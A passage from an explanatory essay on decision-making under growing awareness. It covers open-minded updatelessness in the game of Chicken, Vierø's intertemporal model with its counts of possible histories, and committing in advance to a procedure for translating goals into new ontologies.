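Suppose the Aitions value each day's utility at 90% of the previous day's, so that praying every day is worth 9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90. If they skip one morning and nothing inexplicable happens, they expect to get 0 that day and return to praying, which is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. If they think the experiment has an even chance of surprising them and praying has none, they should try it when v* is above 99. If they think the experiment's chance is one in ten, v* must be above 171. Suspecting that their beliefs are incomplete therefore gives them a reason to experiment only if they think a surprise would be valuable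 enough and is likely enough. Otherwise they can stay in a steady state despite this suspicion.

### Following the plan one should have made

An updateless agent chooses the plan that looks best from its initial point of view and follows it whatever it observes later. The forum post *Open-minded updatelessness* examines what such an agent should do when it discovers a possibility that its initial point of view left out. It examines this because AI systems that bargain with one another might gain an advantage by committing early, before they have thought of everything that matters.

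Its example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice's opponent can predict her plan and moves first. Suppose Alice gets 1 if only the opponent swerves, −1 if only she swerves and −10 if neither does. She plans never to swerve, since a normal opponent will foresee this and swerve. But the opponent keeps going, and Alice considers for the first time that the opponent might be a "crazy" type who never swerves, whatever she plans.

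A closed-minded agent would ignore the discovery and crash. An open-minded agent asks what probability p it should have given the crazy type at the start, then follows the plan that would have been best with that prior. The plan never to swerve has an expected value of (1 − p) · 1 + p · (−10) = 1 − 11p. If Alice plans to swerve whenever her opponent keeps going, both types keep going and she gets −1. She should therefore swerve if p is above 2/11, or about 18%. If she decides that p should have been 10%, she keeps going because that plan was better from the start. She does so even though she is now sure to crash, since only a crazy opponent would have kept going against that plan.

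Open-mindedness can hurt Alice if she would give the crazy type a high prior. A normal opponent can predict this and keep going to make her think of the crazy type, so that she swerves. The post shows that an agent can't always both follow the best plan under its revised prior and protect itself from such manipulation, and it recommends following the best plan. A commenter objects that agents would then compete to behave strangely to change one another's priors, so the original problem recurs. One reply is that Alice would have wanted to swerve anyway if she had known about crazy opponents from the start. That would justify her choice once she has the right prior, but the post doesn't settle how to find that prior.

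The post also leaves open whether an agent should be open-minded about its values. Alice doesn't need to be, because she values a crash the same before and after she thinks of the crazy type. But an agent in an ontological crisis can't work out which plan it should have made until it has utilities for the new states.

### What remains unplannable

Preparation becomes harder the further ahead an agent looks. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the theory of unknown outcomes to many periods. With two acts and only one known outcome, there are 4 possible histories after one period, 38 after two and 618 after three. An ordinary tree with four branches at each point would have 4, 16 and 64. To keep the problem manageable, Vierø assumes the agent groups unknown outcomes together instead of treating each one separately.

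Vierø's agent can plan for discoveries as far as it can describe them, with instructions such as "if this act has a new result, try the other one". But it can't make a complete plan that is sure to remain the best, because it has to rely on a forecast of its future utility function. After a discovery, it may want to change course while still thinking that the original plan was right given what it knew. The model also keeps the set of available acts fixed, so it doesn't cover the discovery of new acts.

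An agent could go further and commit in advance to a procedure for translating its goal, such as de Blanc's method of matching the way two models behave. It can do this without knowing any of the new terms, but it can't check whether it will like the result. For example, until the four-place agent thinks of a longer corridor, "two steps from the left end" and "one step from the right end" are the same event, so it must give them the same utility and has no reason to ask which it wants.
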